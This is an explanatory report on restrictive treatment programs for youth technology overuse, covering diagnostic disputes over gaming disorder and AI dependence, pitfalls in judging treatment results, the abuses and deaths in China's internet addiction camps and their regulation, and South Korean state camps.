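# What restrictive treatment programs for youth technology overuse teach about remedies for AI dependence

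## What is being treated, what makes a program restrictive, and how can its results be judged?

Restrictive treatment programs for technology overuse take a young person out of the home, cut off games and the internet, and control daily life and outside contact, often without the young person's agreement. Since the 2000s, parents and governments have turned to private military-style schools in China, public and hospital camps elsewhere in Asia, and wilderness expeditions and residential clinics in the United States. Most of these programs developed in response to gaming and general internet use, but some of their clients now come because of chatbots. *What is tech addiction?* (Stoller, 2026) describes Sarah Hill, a young woman whose use of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, became so consuming that she flunked out of college. She went to reSTART, a residential center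 near Seattle.

Lessons from gamers are more likely to apply to someone like Hill if both have the same problem, but psychiatrists haven't fully agreed on what problem the gamers have.

### Gaming disorder and its neighbours

Psychiatrists work from two main manuals, which classify problem gaming differently. The eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), published by the World Health Organization (WHO), includes gaming disorder as a full diagnosis. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite the harm. The pattern must also seriously impair family life, school, work or some other important area, normally for at least 12 months.

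The American Psychiatric Association has been more cautious. In 2013 it placed "internet gaming disorder" in the section of the DSM-5 reserved for conditions needing more research, where it remains, according to the association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026). The proposed diagnosis requires at least five of nine criteria within a year. These are preoccupation with games, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance (needing ever more play), failed attempts to stop, loss of other interests, continued play despite known problems, lying about gaming, playing to escape a bad mood, and losing or endangering a relationship, job or education.

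That "any five" rule is looser than it sounds. Two patients with five symptoms each may share only one of the nine, and 256 different combinations qualify. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, note this criticism along with another: gamers without the disorder also play to escape bad feelings, so that criterion separates the groups poorly. (They add, fairly, that most DSM-5 diagnoses have the same loose structure.)

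Estimates of how many people have the disorder vary accordingly. Nagata and colleagues put the figure at 6–10% of adolescents and young adults worldwide, while the American Psychiatric Association puts it at 2–3% of people of all ages. The gap is partly due to age, since adolescent samples tend to produce higher figures, and partly due to method. One meta-analysis in the Nagata overview found 3.05% across all its studies and 1.96% in those with stricter sampling.

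Problematic internet use is broader still, covering any internet use that a person has trouble controlling and that causes harm. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, and it isn't a diagnosis in either manual. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) notes that current methods often can't establish whether the internet use is the primary disorder or a by-product of depression, anxiety, trauma or conflict with other people. The distinction matters for treatment. If a depressed boy games to cope, a camp that takes away the game removes his way of coping without treating the depression.

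### AI dependence

A person has AI dependence when they struggle to reduce their use of a chatbot or AI companion and that use displaces sleep, school, work or relationships. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Vasiliu notes that neither manual recognises a disorder of chatbot use. According to a 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, it is "far too early" to add one.

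Researchers don't share a vocabulary either. Vasiliu ranks problematic use as the mildest condition, followed by dependence and then addiction, and allows that a "dependent" person may still be in control, which is a milder sense of the word than the one given above. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found writers using "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably for what look like different things. Some studies concerned compulsive use, others people handing their thinking over to the machine, and others emotional attachment to it. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided and a student who is in love with a chatbot may both count as "AI dependent" in this literature, though it's hard to see why they would need the same treatment.

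Heavy use alone doesn't qualify as problematic use. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) adopts a test from earlier research that distinguishes problematic from frequent use by negative consequences, loss of control and the displacement of valued activities. Hours of use are a poor measure of these. A programmer may use a chatbot all day at work without harm, whereas Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man whose sleep and work suffered when he spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers on ChatGPT.

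Estimates of AI dependence vary greatly depending on who makes them. Vasiliu cites a questionnaire study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent at the start and 24% a semester later. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures differ more than a hundredfold but don't necessarily conflict. The adolescents described themselves, while OpenAI searched one week of conversations for one kind of dependence. Most people also don't use ChatGPT as a companion.

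Delusions that develop in conversation with a chatbot are a separate problem. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines them as persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build together through sustained interaction, and distinguishes them from general emotional harm. One person can have both problems. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months, her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night, and she withdrew from people. Then she noticed the replies resembled what she wished her husband would say, and concluded that he was secretly writing them. Her treatment consisted of antipsychotic medication, psychotherapy, restoring her sleep and reducing her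 chatbot use, and her symptoms faded over some weeks.

Treuer and Incze are careful not to claim that the chatbot caused the psychosis, since a person who is becoming ill may seek out a chatbot because of the illness. The practical point holds either way. Someone with a fixed delusion needs a psychiatrist, and a program that assesses only screen habits could miss it. The overlap doesn't seem to be exotic: the American Psychological Association surveyed US psychologists in April 2026, and epocrates reported that, among those whose patients used chatbots socially or for mental health, 36% had seen patients become dependent and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions. (Those are shares of psychologists. The share of patients could be far smaller.)

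### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for the plaintiff in a 2026 lawsuit against Meta and Google, argues in Stoller's article that compulsive technology use affects the brain's reward circuits much as drugs do. Imaging studies of people with gaming or social media disorders have found brain changes resembling those in gamblers. The evidence on chatbots is mostly users' own accounts. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after quitting. Conflict and relapse are two of the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction; the others are salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), withdrawal, tolerance and mood modification. Because Shen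 and colleagues searched specifically for posts about addictive use, their study is decent evidence that such cases exist but can't show how common they are.

Matching symptoms can mislead because much of ordinary life matches too. Someone newly in love thinks about one person constantly, is miserable when they are apart, and goes back after resolving not to. Writing about social media, Gunschera (2026) warns that relying on similar symptoms alone can turn normal behaviour into pathology and miss the process that keeps the harmful behaviour going.

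Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood tested how the label "addiction" affects Instagram users. In a survey of 380 American users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. The researchers suspect that news coverage explains the gap. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American articles containing "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their own use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

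If that result also holds for teenagers in treatment, a program that begins by teaching a fifteen-year-old that he is an addict may be undermining the confidence he needs to change. It may not hold, because Anderson and Wood studied adults, few of whom had a serious problem, and measured how much control people felt they had, not whether they later cut down. There is also a risk in playing the problem down. Nagata and colleagues object that talk of "moral panic" can understate the impairment of the minority whose gaming is persistent and disabling.

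*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among chatbot users. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent on AI. As a group, those 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Anderson and Wood had concluded that people overestimate their addiction, but Milton and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires miss something. Their participants mostly had in mind constant use, delegating tasks and a fear of losing skills, which questionnaires modelled on addiction may not measure. Both conclusions could be right for the groups studied, but neither gives much support to a clinic deciding whom to admit by whether they call themselves addicted or dependent.

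### Four features of restriction

A program can be restrictive in four ways, which can be combined differently: it can remove the young person from home; require abstinence from the technology; control contact with family, friends and outside authorities; and accept the parents' consent in place of the young person's own. The table shows the usual pattern for each program type, though individual facilities depart from it.

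| Program type | Removal from home | Abstinence | Control of outside contact | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special training schools, China | Yes, often for months | Yes | Strict | Parents', often against the child's will |
| Public camps, South Korea | Yes, for days or weeks | Yes | Phones handed in | Family applies |
| Hospital-style camp, Japan | Yes, nine days | Yes | No phones | Young person takes part voluntarily |
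| Wilderness therapy, United States | Yes, for weeks or months | Yes | Strict, mainly letters | Usually parents' |
| Residential treatment (reSTART) | Yes, often for months | Yes | No smartphones | Adult clients' own |

Every program in the table involves removal and abstinence. The programs differ most in the last two columns, which bear most directly on safety. A teenager who agreed to come and can phone home has two ways of ending mistreatment that a teenager in a closed institution lacks.

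Separating the features also helps in judging what works. *Bio-psychosocial factors of children and adolescents with internet gaming disorder* (Sugaya, Shirasaka and colleagues, 2019) describes the Japanese camp, where participants gave up every digital device and had cognitive behavioural therapy (structured talking treatment for the thoughts and habits that maintain a problem), personal counselling, medical lectures and outdoor activities. If such a camp helps, the cause might be the abstinence, the therapy, or nine days outdoors with other teenagers. A result for the whole program can't justify any single restriction within it, and some parts of the program are available to a child who sleeps at home.

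### Reading the results

Much of the evidence on treatment programs comes from before-and-after studies, in which staff measure participants on arrival and again later, then report the change. This design is weak because people who enter treatment at their worst tend to improve even without it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its size is easy to calculate.

Suppose families enrol a child who scores 2 standard deviations above average on a gaming questionnaire. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, this child scores 70.) Suppose also that scores correlate 0.6 over time, where 1 would mean that everyone keeps exactly the same relative position and 0 that the first score is no guide to the second. The expected later score is the first score multiplied by the correlation:

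$$E[z_{\text{later}}] = r \times z_{\text{first}} = 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$$

The child's score drops by 0.8 standard deviations, from 70 to 62, without any treatment. A very high score usually reflects both a lasting tendency and temporary circumstances, perhaps a new game or a break-up, and those circumstances have mostly passed by the second measurement.

If scores follow a bell curve, the later scores of the children in this example scatter around 1.2 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$, so about 84% of them will score lower the second time. A camp that had no effect could therefore truthfully advertise that about five in six children improved.

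How much real programs benefit from this depends on how stable the problem is. One review in the Nagata overview found that symptoms of internet gaming disorder were often unstable, which suggests a large effect. At a correlation of 0.4, the expected fall grows to 1.2. The effect would be smaller if programs admitted only children whose problem had lasted a year, as WHO's definition normally requires, because a problem that has lasted that long is less likely to be at a temporary peak. But a family in crisis may seek treatment sooner.

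The remedy is a comparison group of similar children who are measured at the same times but don't get the treatment. If untreated children fall from 2 to 1.2 and treated children fall from 2 to 0.9, the treatment accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.1 drop that a before-and-after study would have reported. Finding similar children is hard. Treatment at reSTART, for example, costs around $1,000 a day, and families who can afford that probably differ from those who can't in other ways that affect recovery. The best solution is to assign children at random, for instance to immediate treatment or a waiting list.

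Differences like that 0.3 are called effect sizes, written as *d* or *g* (*g* includes a small correction for small samples). By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so regression to the mean alone produced a "large" effect in the example. An effect size also depends on whose standard deviation researchers divide by. Children in a clinic resemble one another more than children in general, and if their scores spread only half as widely, the same fall of 0.8 becomes an effect size of 1.6.

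Attrition, the loss of participants before follow-up, can also make a program look more successful than it is. If 100 teenagers finish a program, 60 answer a survey a year later, and 45 of those are doing well, the program can report 75% success. If the 40 who didn't answer have all relapsed, the true figure is 45%. Teenagers who are back to gaming all night seem less likely than the others to return a survey.

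Finally, results depend on who fills in the questionnaire and where. In a Swedish study that Sugaya and colleagues cite, 1.3% of adolescents had internet gaming disorder by their own ratings and 2.4% by their parents'. Lying about gaming is one of the nine criteria for the disorder, so teenagers may underreport their symptoms, but parents who have paid for a program have a reason to see improvement. Answers are even less reliable from a teenager who is still in the program and believes that good answers bring an earlier release. A camp without devices reduces gaming to zero whether or not the treatment works, so its effect is better measured months later, when the teenager is at home and has a phone again.

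Questionnaires may not measure AI dependence accurately. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists several scales, including one built on the DSM-5's addiction criteria and one adapted from a social media addiction scale. Given what Milton and colleagues found, a program could lower its clients' scores on such a scale without changing the problem they meant when they called themselves dependent. Changes in sleep, school attendance and time spent with other people would be harder to dispute.

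## What happened in China's internet addiction camps?

China's first clinic for internet addiction opened in March 2005 on the grounds of a military hospital in Beijing. A public psychiatric hospital in Shandong province followed a year later and gave teenagers electric shocks. Hundreds of private schools also entered the business, and instructors at some of them beat students to death.

### Tao Ran's clinic in Beijing

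Tao Ran, an army psychologist, ran the government-owned Beijing clinic. Taipei Times (2005) reported that the clinic had 11 doctors and a dozen nurses, caring mostly for patients aged 14 to 24 who had lost sleep, weight and friends because of their computer use.

According to Time's *Postcard from Beijing*, most patients had to stay three months, cut off from the outside world, with no phones or computers. They got up at about 6:30 and went to bed at 9:30, with military drills, therapy sessions, reading and sport in between. Smithsonian Magazine's *China Now Has Up to 250 Boot Camps to Cure Teens* also describes counselling and simulated war games with laser guns. Parents had to stay for several weeks of treatment too, because Tao blamed many cases on "parenting mistakes". Pew Research Center gives the price of the Beijing camp as 9,300 yuan a month (about $1,200), nearly four times the city's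 average salary.

Tao gave two accounts of his patients' problems. In The Christian Science Monitor's *In an increasingly wired China, rehab for Internet addicts*, he said they couldn't adjust to school and society and were trying to escape their difficulties. In Computerworld's *Chinese Web addicts get boot camp therapy*, he said internet addiction had set off their psychological symptoms and family problems. Both may be true of the same teenager, but if he games to escape an unbearable school, taking away the internet won't change the school. The therapy and the parents' sessions might at least have helped with that.

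His diagnostic work was similarly loose. Tao told The Times that he had studied more than 3,000 people over four years, and that China's early clinics had supplied enough patients for proper scientific analysis. The resulting manual treated internet addiction as similar to compulsive gambling or alcoholism. A large sample of patients can show what severe cases look like, but setting a threshold also requires data on heavy users who don't need treatment. According to NBC Connecticut's *China to Stop Shocking Internet Addicts out of Habit*, one symptom on the Chinese psychologists' list was being online for more than six hours a day, though hours alone are a poor guide to harm. Officials also split the condition into five types, according to Sixth Tone's *Internet Addiction Clinic Uses Electroshock to Cure Patients* (2016): games, social networking, shopping, pornography and "internet information".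 Together, these seem to cover most of what teenagers do online.

Tao claimed a 75% success rate. Mother Jones' *Inside the Chinese Boot Camps Designed to Break Video Game Addiction* (2015) reported the figure when the centre had 70 patients, mostly boys, and its treatment could include brain scans and medication. The only source for the figure is the clinic itself. A 75% rate would be remarkable if "success" meant a year at home without relapse, but unimpressive if it meant a lower addiction score at discharge, because regression to the mean alone can produce a higher rate.

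### Electric shocks in Linyi

In 2006 the psychiatrist Yang Yongxin opened an Internet Addiction Treatment Center inside the public mental hospital in Linyi, Shandong. By May 2009 more than 100 children were confined there, according to China Media Project's *China soul searches its obsession with web addiction* (2009). Staff passed an electric current through electrodes attached to the children's temples or fingers.

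Computerwoche's *China bans shock treatment for Internet addiction* reports that the hospital intended the shocks to make patients associate internet use with something unpleasant. Doctors call this aversion therapy, and it depends on pairing the two.

Gu Jinnan, a 22-year-old who spoke to Sixth Tone under a pseudonym, said his mother had sent him to Linyi because he played games in an internet cafe for more than three hours a day. In Room 13, seven men held him in a chair while a clinician put four needles into his hands and ran a current through them. When he begged his mother to take him home, he was shocked again for it. The centre had more than 80 rules, and breaking one could mean another trip to Room 13. Gu went back often, once for becoming too close to a female patient, though he said he had only greeted her. None of these offences involved a computer, so the shocks could hardly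 have taught him to dislike using one. Zhao Zhenhai, a psychiatrist at a Beijing hospital, told Sixth Tone that the method was "less like treatment and more like punishment."

Yang's unit required parents to sign a contract acknowledging the electric treatment before the hospital would admit their child, Mail & Guardian reported. The centre then encouraged them to join a parents' association, which gave them a part in the treatment. Gu said his parents' complete trust in Yang made him more desperate than the physical pain did. Parents are usually the only outsiders a confined teenager can appeal to, and in Linyi teenagers could be shocked for appealing to them.

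On 13 July 2009 the Ministry of Health announced that it had told Shandong's health authorities to stop the shock treatment. It had found no clinical evidence, in China or abroad, that shocks cure internet addiction, and it wasn't satisfied that they were safe. Tao Ran said that experts meeting at the ministry had signed a recommendation for the ban. Reports differ on whether the order applied outside Shandong. *Ministry pulls plug on shock therapy for Web addicts* (Lan, 2009) describes an instruction covering the province's hospitals, while Computerwoche describes a nationwide ban that singled out Linyi. Shine's *Net addicts shock therapy unwired* reports that the ministry suspended clinical licences but would still consider applications for scientific ones.

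The hospital said it had already given up the shocks because of public opinion. If so, it later resumed them, because Gu's three-month stay ended in early 2016. Yang was still giving shocks that August, at a lower current, and the Linyi authorities declared the practice legal because it wasn't electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). They may be right that it wasn't ECT, which treats severe depression and some other disorders by inducing a seizure and doesn't involve needles in the hands. But according to Mail & Guardian, the ministry had asked for an end to "electrical stimulation" for internet addiction, which plainly includes the treatment given in Room 13.

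Both figures that sources give for the number of patients come from Yang. He claimed close to 3,000 in 2009 and more than 6,000 by 2016, probably because the program admitted patients for seven more years. If his counts are correct, around half of his patients arrived after the ministry's order. The larger figure is the number who completed the program, and they may not all have received shocks. However, Lan writes that staff had shocked more than 3,000 young people by July 2009.

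### The private training schools

Tao and Yang worked in hospitals, but most of the special training schools, private military-style institutions that took in adolescents for internet overuse or disobedience, had no medical standing. Rough guesses at the number of treatment centres include up to 250 (Smithsonian Magazine), about 300 (Custer, *Internet Internment, Part II*, 2014) and more than 300 (Global Voices, 2009). *When Chinese parents outsource control over their adult children* (Global Voices, 2026) notes that there is still no official count, and the schools are hard to count because they also register as counselling centres, academies and youth-development companies.

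The camps were expensive. One charged 7,000 yuan for a month in 2009, and a school in Zhengzhou charged 5,500 a month in 2014, which was more than the average Chinese worker earned. A state magazine cited in The Star's *China live-streams expose minors undergoing harsh training designed for ‘rebellious youth’* (2026) put the usual range by 2026 at 8,000 to 20,000 yuan a month. It also reported that staff at such schools had beaten or sexually assaulted teenagers who were made to express gratitude on camera.

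Some contracts allowed violence. The parents who paid 7,000 yuan, and whose son died within a day of arriving, had signed one stating that the centre "would not exclude the use of suffering and punishment", so long as it didn't damage the child's health.

Young people were often taken to the camps under false pretences. Chen, in *Inside China’s battle to keep internet addiction in check*, describes two men who told a 14-year-old that they were education officials investigating his truancy and took him to a detox centre. *失控的监护“外包”* (Lu, 2026), a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes staff of a Guangzhou centre using almost the same story in 2023 on a girl with severe depression. Her mother, Zhang Xin, had agreed to the plan and stayed away because she couldn't face watching.

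The Paper also interviewed Li Yu, who was 16 when a hospital diagnosed her with severe depression. She was about to start boarding at a school for make-up artists, and her mother said they were going out to buy bedding. Instead, her parents drove her to a closed campus in Chongqing, where two female students searched her and took her phone. The fee was 29,800 yuan for six months. Every Monday evening students wrote letters home, which an instructor read first. When Li mentioned in one letter that a classmate had been punished, the instructor made her rewrite it, then posted a photo of the new version in the family chat group. When her parents visited about a month later, she cried but didn't dare tell them why.

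China Newsweek's *这哪里是戒网瘾，这是戒六亲！* (2026) also reports medical neglect. A woman with bipolar disorder told the magazine that her drug required regular blood tests to set the dose. The school's "psychology teacher" read the package leaflet instead. Students there told one another that nobody could go to hospital in the first month, however ill they became. At another school, in the mountains of Shanxi, staff shaved the head of a young man with depression, made him run ten kilometres a day and had him shout "I love you, instructor" during training.

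People who speak to journalists about a school are likely to have had a bad time there, so these interviews can't be used to estimate what share of students suffered such treatment. But interviewees from schools hundreds of kilometres apart described very similar methods. Because letters were censored, satisfied messages from current students are very weak evidence against these accounts.

### Deaths and injuries

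Deng Senshan was 15 when his parents sent him to a training camp in Nanning, in southern China, on 1 August 2009. He was dead by three the next morning. Fellow students said that a teacher had beaten him, local officials reported several marks on his body, and the authorities detained four trainers, according to ABC News' *Chinese teen dies at Internet addiction rehab camp* (2009). (Global Voices placed the camp in Guangzhou and gave his age as 16, but the state news agency Xinhua reported Nanning and 15.)

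In 2014 a 19-year-old woman, whom Custer calls Ling Ling, died at the Zhengzhou school. Teachers were punishing her and another girl with fitness drills. According to a surviving classmate, the teachers repeatedly picked Ling Ling up by her arms and legs and dropped her on the ground. When she vomited blood and couldn't get up, they apparently thought she was faking and went on beating her. The autopsy found that a blow to the head had killed her.

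A teenager in Anhui province died in 2017, two days after entering a camp. BBC News' *Teen's death at Chinese internet addiction camp sparks anger* describes the public outrage that followed.

Custer also cites a tally by a Chinese newspaper, The Mirror, which found 12 cases of abuse at such schools over four years, seven of them fatal. He calls the schools' mortality rates "terrifyingly high", but the tally doesn't establish a mortality rate, which would require the number of students who passed through the schools. The proportion of fatal cases is also unreliable, because a newspaper is far more likely to hear about a death than a beating. The tally is better read as a minimum. In four of the five non-fatal cases, the parents said that their child's addiction had become worse, though five families whose children had been abused aren't a fair sample of the schools' customers.

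In these three cases, the violence came soon after arrival. Deng died less than a day after arriving at the camp, the Anhui teenager died after two days, and a 13-year-old in Liaoning province had a broken collarbone after two hours. Inspecting each new student's condition a week after arrival would have been too late to protect any of them.

Other harm lasted long after the teenagers left. Caixin's *Teens Beaten, Whipped and Locked Up in Dark Room* (2017) identified dozens of teenagers scarred by mistreatment at Yuzhang, a private academy that advertised training in obedience and filial piety. One former student hardly spoke to anyone afterwards and always carried a knife so that nobody could hurt him. The film-maker Zhang Mengtai spent a month in an internet addiction clinic at 17 and told Sixth Tone that it still haunted him more than a decade later.

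After Deng's death, Tao Ran argued that such deaths were bound to happen because few camps used scientific methods and most relied on crude military discipline. He added that 40% of internet addicts had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so they would inevitably clash with instructors who demanded that they keep still. His argument has some merit, since the deaths described here happened in private camps and schools, and a trained clinician is more likely than a drill instructor to recognise that a girl vomiting blood isn't faking. But Yang was a psychiatrist, and his unit at a public hospital in Linyi gave children electric shocks for years. Tao's own patients also marched to the orders of drill sergeants, which seems unsuitable if 40% of them had ADHD. His argument is a good reason to require medical staff, but having them didn't guarantee decent treatment in Linyi.

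### Why parents paid

Many parents came to these places after trying everything else they knew of. Yang (2013), reporting for China Daily, met an 18-year-old and his mother who had travelled more than 800 kilometres overnight to Tao's clinic. It was their third trip to Beijing in six months to find a hospital that could help. Caixin found that Yuzhang's customers had turned to it as a last resort because schools, community centres and social services lacked the resources to treat addiction. Luo, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Cresce l'industria cinese della disciplina*, say the present industry also fills a gap left by public services.

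Zhang Xin, the mother in The Paper's report, chose a centre carefully. After her daughter was diagnosed at 12, Zhang bought psychology books, took the girl out of school and spent two years going from hospital to hospital. When a friend mentioned training schools, she visited several provinces to inspect them and questioned staff for four or five hours at a time. She and her husband were about to board a flight to one school when they saw a news report of staff there slapping children, and they cancelled. She finally chose a new, small centre with pleasant surroundings, whose staff repeatedly promised not to hit anyone.

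After that, Zhang could visit only at times the centre offered, for an hour, with a teacher in the room. Her daughter was thinner but was sleeping at normal hours, had made friends and had learned a dance. Zhang took this for recovery, but she couldn't tell from a supervised visit how staff treated the girl the rest of the time.

Other parents wanted discipline and knew roughly what they were paying for. Shang Manqing, a lawyer in the Yuzhang case, told China Newsweek that many parents approve of physical punishment, and that this is partly why police are reluctant to open cases.

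### Why regulation failed

The 2009 order concerned a medical treatment and went to health officials, who had little authority over schools. Custer found that some of the schools where students died had been operating illegally, while others had registered as non-profits or under another category. Several were still open in 2014. When the abuse at Yuzhang became public in 2017, officials promised to investigate and to supervise private education more closely. Sixth Tone reported that internet users found this response perfunctory and argued that such centres should be shut down immediately.

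By then the central government had drafted a law. According to China Digital Times' *China to Ban Abuse of Children at Web Detox Camps* (2017), the January 2017 draft would have banned electroshock and physical punishment in the camps but did not specify which punishments. Tao welcomed it and said he had seen teenagers return from other camps with signs of psychological trauma. The rules came into force in January 2024 as the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, which forbid anyone to use abuse or coercion in response to a minor's internet addiction.

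In February 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a broader ban that prohibited any organisation or individual from running programs to correct minors' bad behaviour, whether as summer camps, special training or after-school tuition. On paper, this outlawed the industry's core business. Yuan Ningning, a law professor who helped draft the ban, told China Newsweek that it hasn't done so in practice because it is an administrative document with less force than a statute and doesn't specify who should enforce it. Education officials can say that the companies are neither schools nor tuition centres, police handle crimes rather than supervise businesses, and market regulators license any company with its papers in order. China's mental health law also sets no qualifications for offering counselling, so almost anyone can register a company and sell it.

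Chongqing Fumiao, a company that claimed to have had nearly 1,000 students at its peak, sold psychological help, but the only special permit it held was for catering. One mother paid it almost 60,000 yuan because her 26-year-old son stayed at home earning money by playing games for other people. A teacher there advised her to tell her son they were going on holiday. He spent 82 days inside, and when she learned how the company had treated him, she complained to every office she could find.

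- The education commission replied that it could step in only if the students were under 18. (The mother said that the company moved its minors elsewhere before inspections.)
- The market regulator replied that the company had a valid business licence.
- The police concluded in March 2026 that this wasn't unlawful detention, because the company had a contract with the parents, had taken payment and meant to cure bad habits.
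- A court ordered a partial refund but held that the contract was valid and that neither side had broken it. She appealed.

The police reasoning is the most troubling of the four. The son was an adult, so his parents had no legal power to consent for him, and locking someone in with good intentions doesn't make the stay voluntary. In late June, as complaints mounted, a shareholder bused 202 students to another district and continued operating under a different company's name. A team from several departments ordered a halt in July and began sending the students home.

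The camps now regularly take adults. *In China's Youth Rehabilitation Industry, Abduction and Abuse Run Rampant* (Xu, Yao and Lu, 2026) describes men coming for a 31-year-old former delivery driver who had been out of work for five months. Global Voices describes a 21-year-old music student whose parents objected to her boyfriend. Employees posing as police drove her to an institution in Henan that offered "internet addiction rehabilitation", and staff told her she could leave once she had forgotten him. She got out after 11 days, and the police declined to open a case, finding "no criminal facts". Twenty years after the first clinic, "internet addiction" can mean nearly anything parents dislike. AI dependence has no agreed threshold either, and a company could stretch that label just as easily.

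In the first half of 2026, six central bodies, including the police, education and health ministries, ordered a clean-up of correction companies. He Qiliang (2026), in *非法教育矫治为祸甚烈，清理整治刻不容缓*, reports that police in the city of Nanyang publicly asked for tips in June, and that the campaign covers companies under names such as counselling, military experience and study tours. Authorities have since shut Rushi, an unlicensed academy, for beating and confining students, and detained three people, including its founder. In October a court heard a former student's lawsuit against Fumiao. She says an instructor beat her because she didn't want to eat food that had gone cold.

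The state has also been expanding its own specialised schools for juvenile delinquents, which are separate from the private training schools. There were 430 by November 2025, according to *China triples the number of specialized schools for juvenile delinquents* (Yang, 2026). These schools are meant for young offenders, so they offer little to the parents of a depressed girl who won't leave her room. The Beijing News's *遏制非法戒网瘾机构乱象不能只靠事后维权* (2026) argues that official help for children with behavioural problems is still in very short supply and that departments have long passed these children back and forth.

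Yuan expects that if closures are the only response, companies will keep shutting and reopening elsewhere. He thinks the government must first decide whether a business built on restricting people's freedom may exist. If so, someone has to set standards and check that they are met before the first student arrives. Otherwise, the law has to specify who will shut the business down.

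## What did the public and hospital camps in South Korea, Japan and Thailand achieve?

Chinese parents mostly bought help from private companies that nobody supervised. South Korean parents could apply at a local counselling office for a camp that the government largely paid for. Hospitals and local authorities in Japan and Thailand ran programs lasting about a week. These camps also took teenagers away from home and kept their phones, so they are a better test than the Chinese schools of whether removal itself helps.

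### South Korea's camps

The Jump Up Internet Rescue School, as described, closely resembled a Chinese camp. *Net-addiction rehab in Korea* (Collier, 2007) repeats a New York Times description of it as part boot camp and part rehab centre, where drill instructors drove young men through military-style obstacle courses and counsellors led group sessions. The Internet Rescue camp in DW's *Net Addiction among Kids Growing in S. Korea* seems to have been gentler, with drumming, pottery, camping, anger management and one-to-one counselling. One boy there, Oh, had sometimes spent 16 hours a day at a computer. The Korea Youth Counseling Institute, which ran the camp, said that boys spent less time online after they went home. Like Tao Ran's 75% figure in Beijing, this is the organiser's own claim.

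How many young Koreans needed such a place depended on who was counting. In 2007 the government believed that up to 30% of under-18s were at risk, according to Pew Research Center's *Boot Camp for Internet Addicts?* (2007). A counsellor told DW that 14.4% of the country's nine million schoolchildren showed signs of addiction, which is about 1.3 million. Years later, BBC Newsround's *South Korean internet addiction camp* cited an official count of just over 140,000 young people who were addicted. "At risk", "showing signs" and "addicted" are different thresholds, but the camps were tiny by any of them. An encyclopedia entry, *Internet addiction in South Korea*, puts attendance at one camp at 1,200 between 2014 and 2019. (It's a weak source, though the figure is plausible for a place that takes about 30 teenagers at a time.)

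The permanent centre is in Muju, in the mountains three hours south of Seoul. In English it is called either the National Center for Youth Internet Addiction Treatment or the National Youth Internet Dream Village. Parents or teachers refer teenagers to its programs, which last two to four weeks, and staff take every device on arrival. A reporter for NPR's *Hooked On The Internet, South Korean Teens Go Into Digital Detox* visited in the summer of 2019, when 32 girls aged 13 to 19 were on the fifth day of a two-week stay. The girls had art classes, played board games and volunteered at a centre for old people. The director, Shim Yong-chool, said that teenagers who depend on their phones fill all their spare time with them, so the staff try to show them other ways to spend it.

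Two of the girls gave different accounts. A 16-year-old who had used her phone for at least eight hours a day said that the stay had been painful, but that she had made friends and now knew she could live without it. A 14-year-old said her hands shook and she couldn't concentrate. She kept thinking about the hearts in a Facebook game, which would vanish if she didn't collect them within three days. At home, her mother used to switch off the internet at ten, and the girl would wait for her to fall asleep, plug it back in and play until dawn. She didn't think the centre was helping and was counting the days until she got her phone back. Shim expected her to improve by the end of the fortnight.

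The Muju centre refers its teenagers to local institutions that work with the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family, so that counselling continues at home. The ministry also runs temporary "healing camps" around the country. Asia Economy's *Saying Goodbye to Internet and Smartphones for a While* reports that follow-up for the 2021 round consisted of one to two months of group counselling for the young people and classes for their parents. Low-income and single-parent families paid nothing, and everyone else paid part of the cost of meals, far less than the Chinese training schools charged. Han reported in January 2022 that, after the government dropped its night-time gaming ban, the ministry was looking for ways to strengthen these services.

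There is little good evidence that the camps work. Nik Jaafar, Bahar and colleagues (2021), in *Are Malaysian Youths Overdependent on the Internet?*, describe an evaluation of a 12-day Korean residential program that combined education with alternative recreation. Participants showed statistically significant improvements on internet addiction scales, as rated by both themselves and their parents, and in depression, gaming time, self-control and well-being. Using two sets of raters strengthens the evidence, but Nik Jaafar and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how much the scores changed, and a statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter. The evaluation, as they describe it, compared participants' scores before and after the program, so regression to the mean could explain all the improvements. They conclude that residential treatment still lacks adequate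 scientific evidence.

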